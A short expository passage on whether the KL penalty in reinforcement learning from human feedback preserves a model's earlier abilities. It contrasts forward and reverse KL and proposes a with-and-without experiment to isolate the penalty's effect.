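The KL penalty may also protect abilities that the training reward does not measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier knowledge better than fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, so the model has to cover all the examples, which takes probability from its old behaviour. Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, so it can shift the responses the model already produces towards higher reward and leave the rest unchanged. But this argument compares two ways of training and does not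 isolate the effect of the penalty. A designer can test what the penalty preserves by training with and without it, choosing checkpoints that do equally well on the new task, and comparing them on the old ones.
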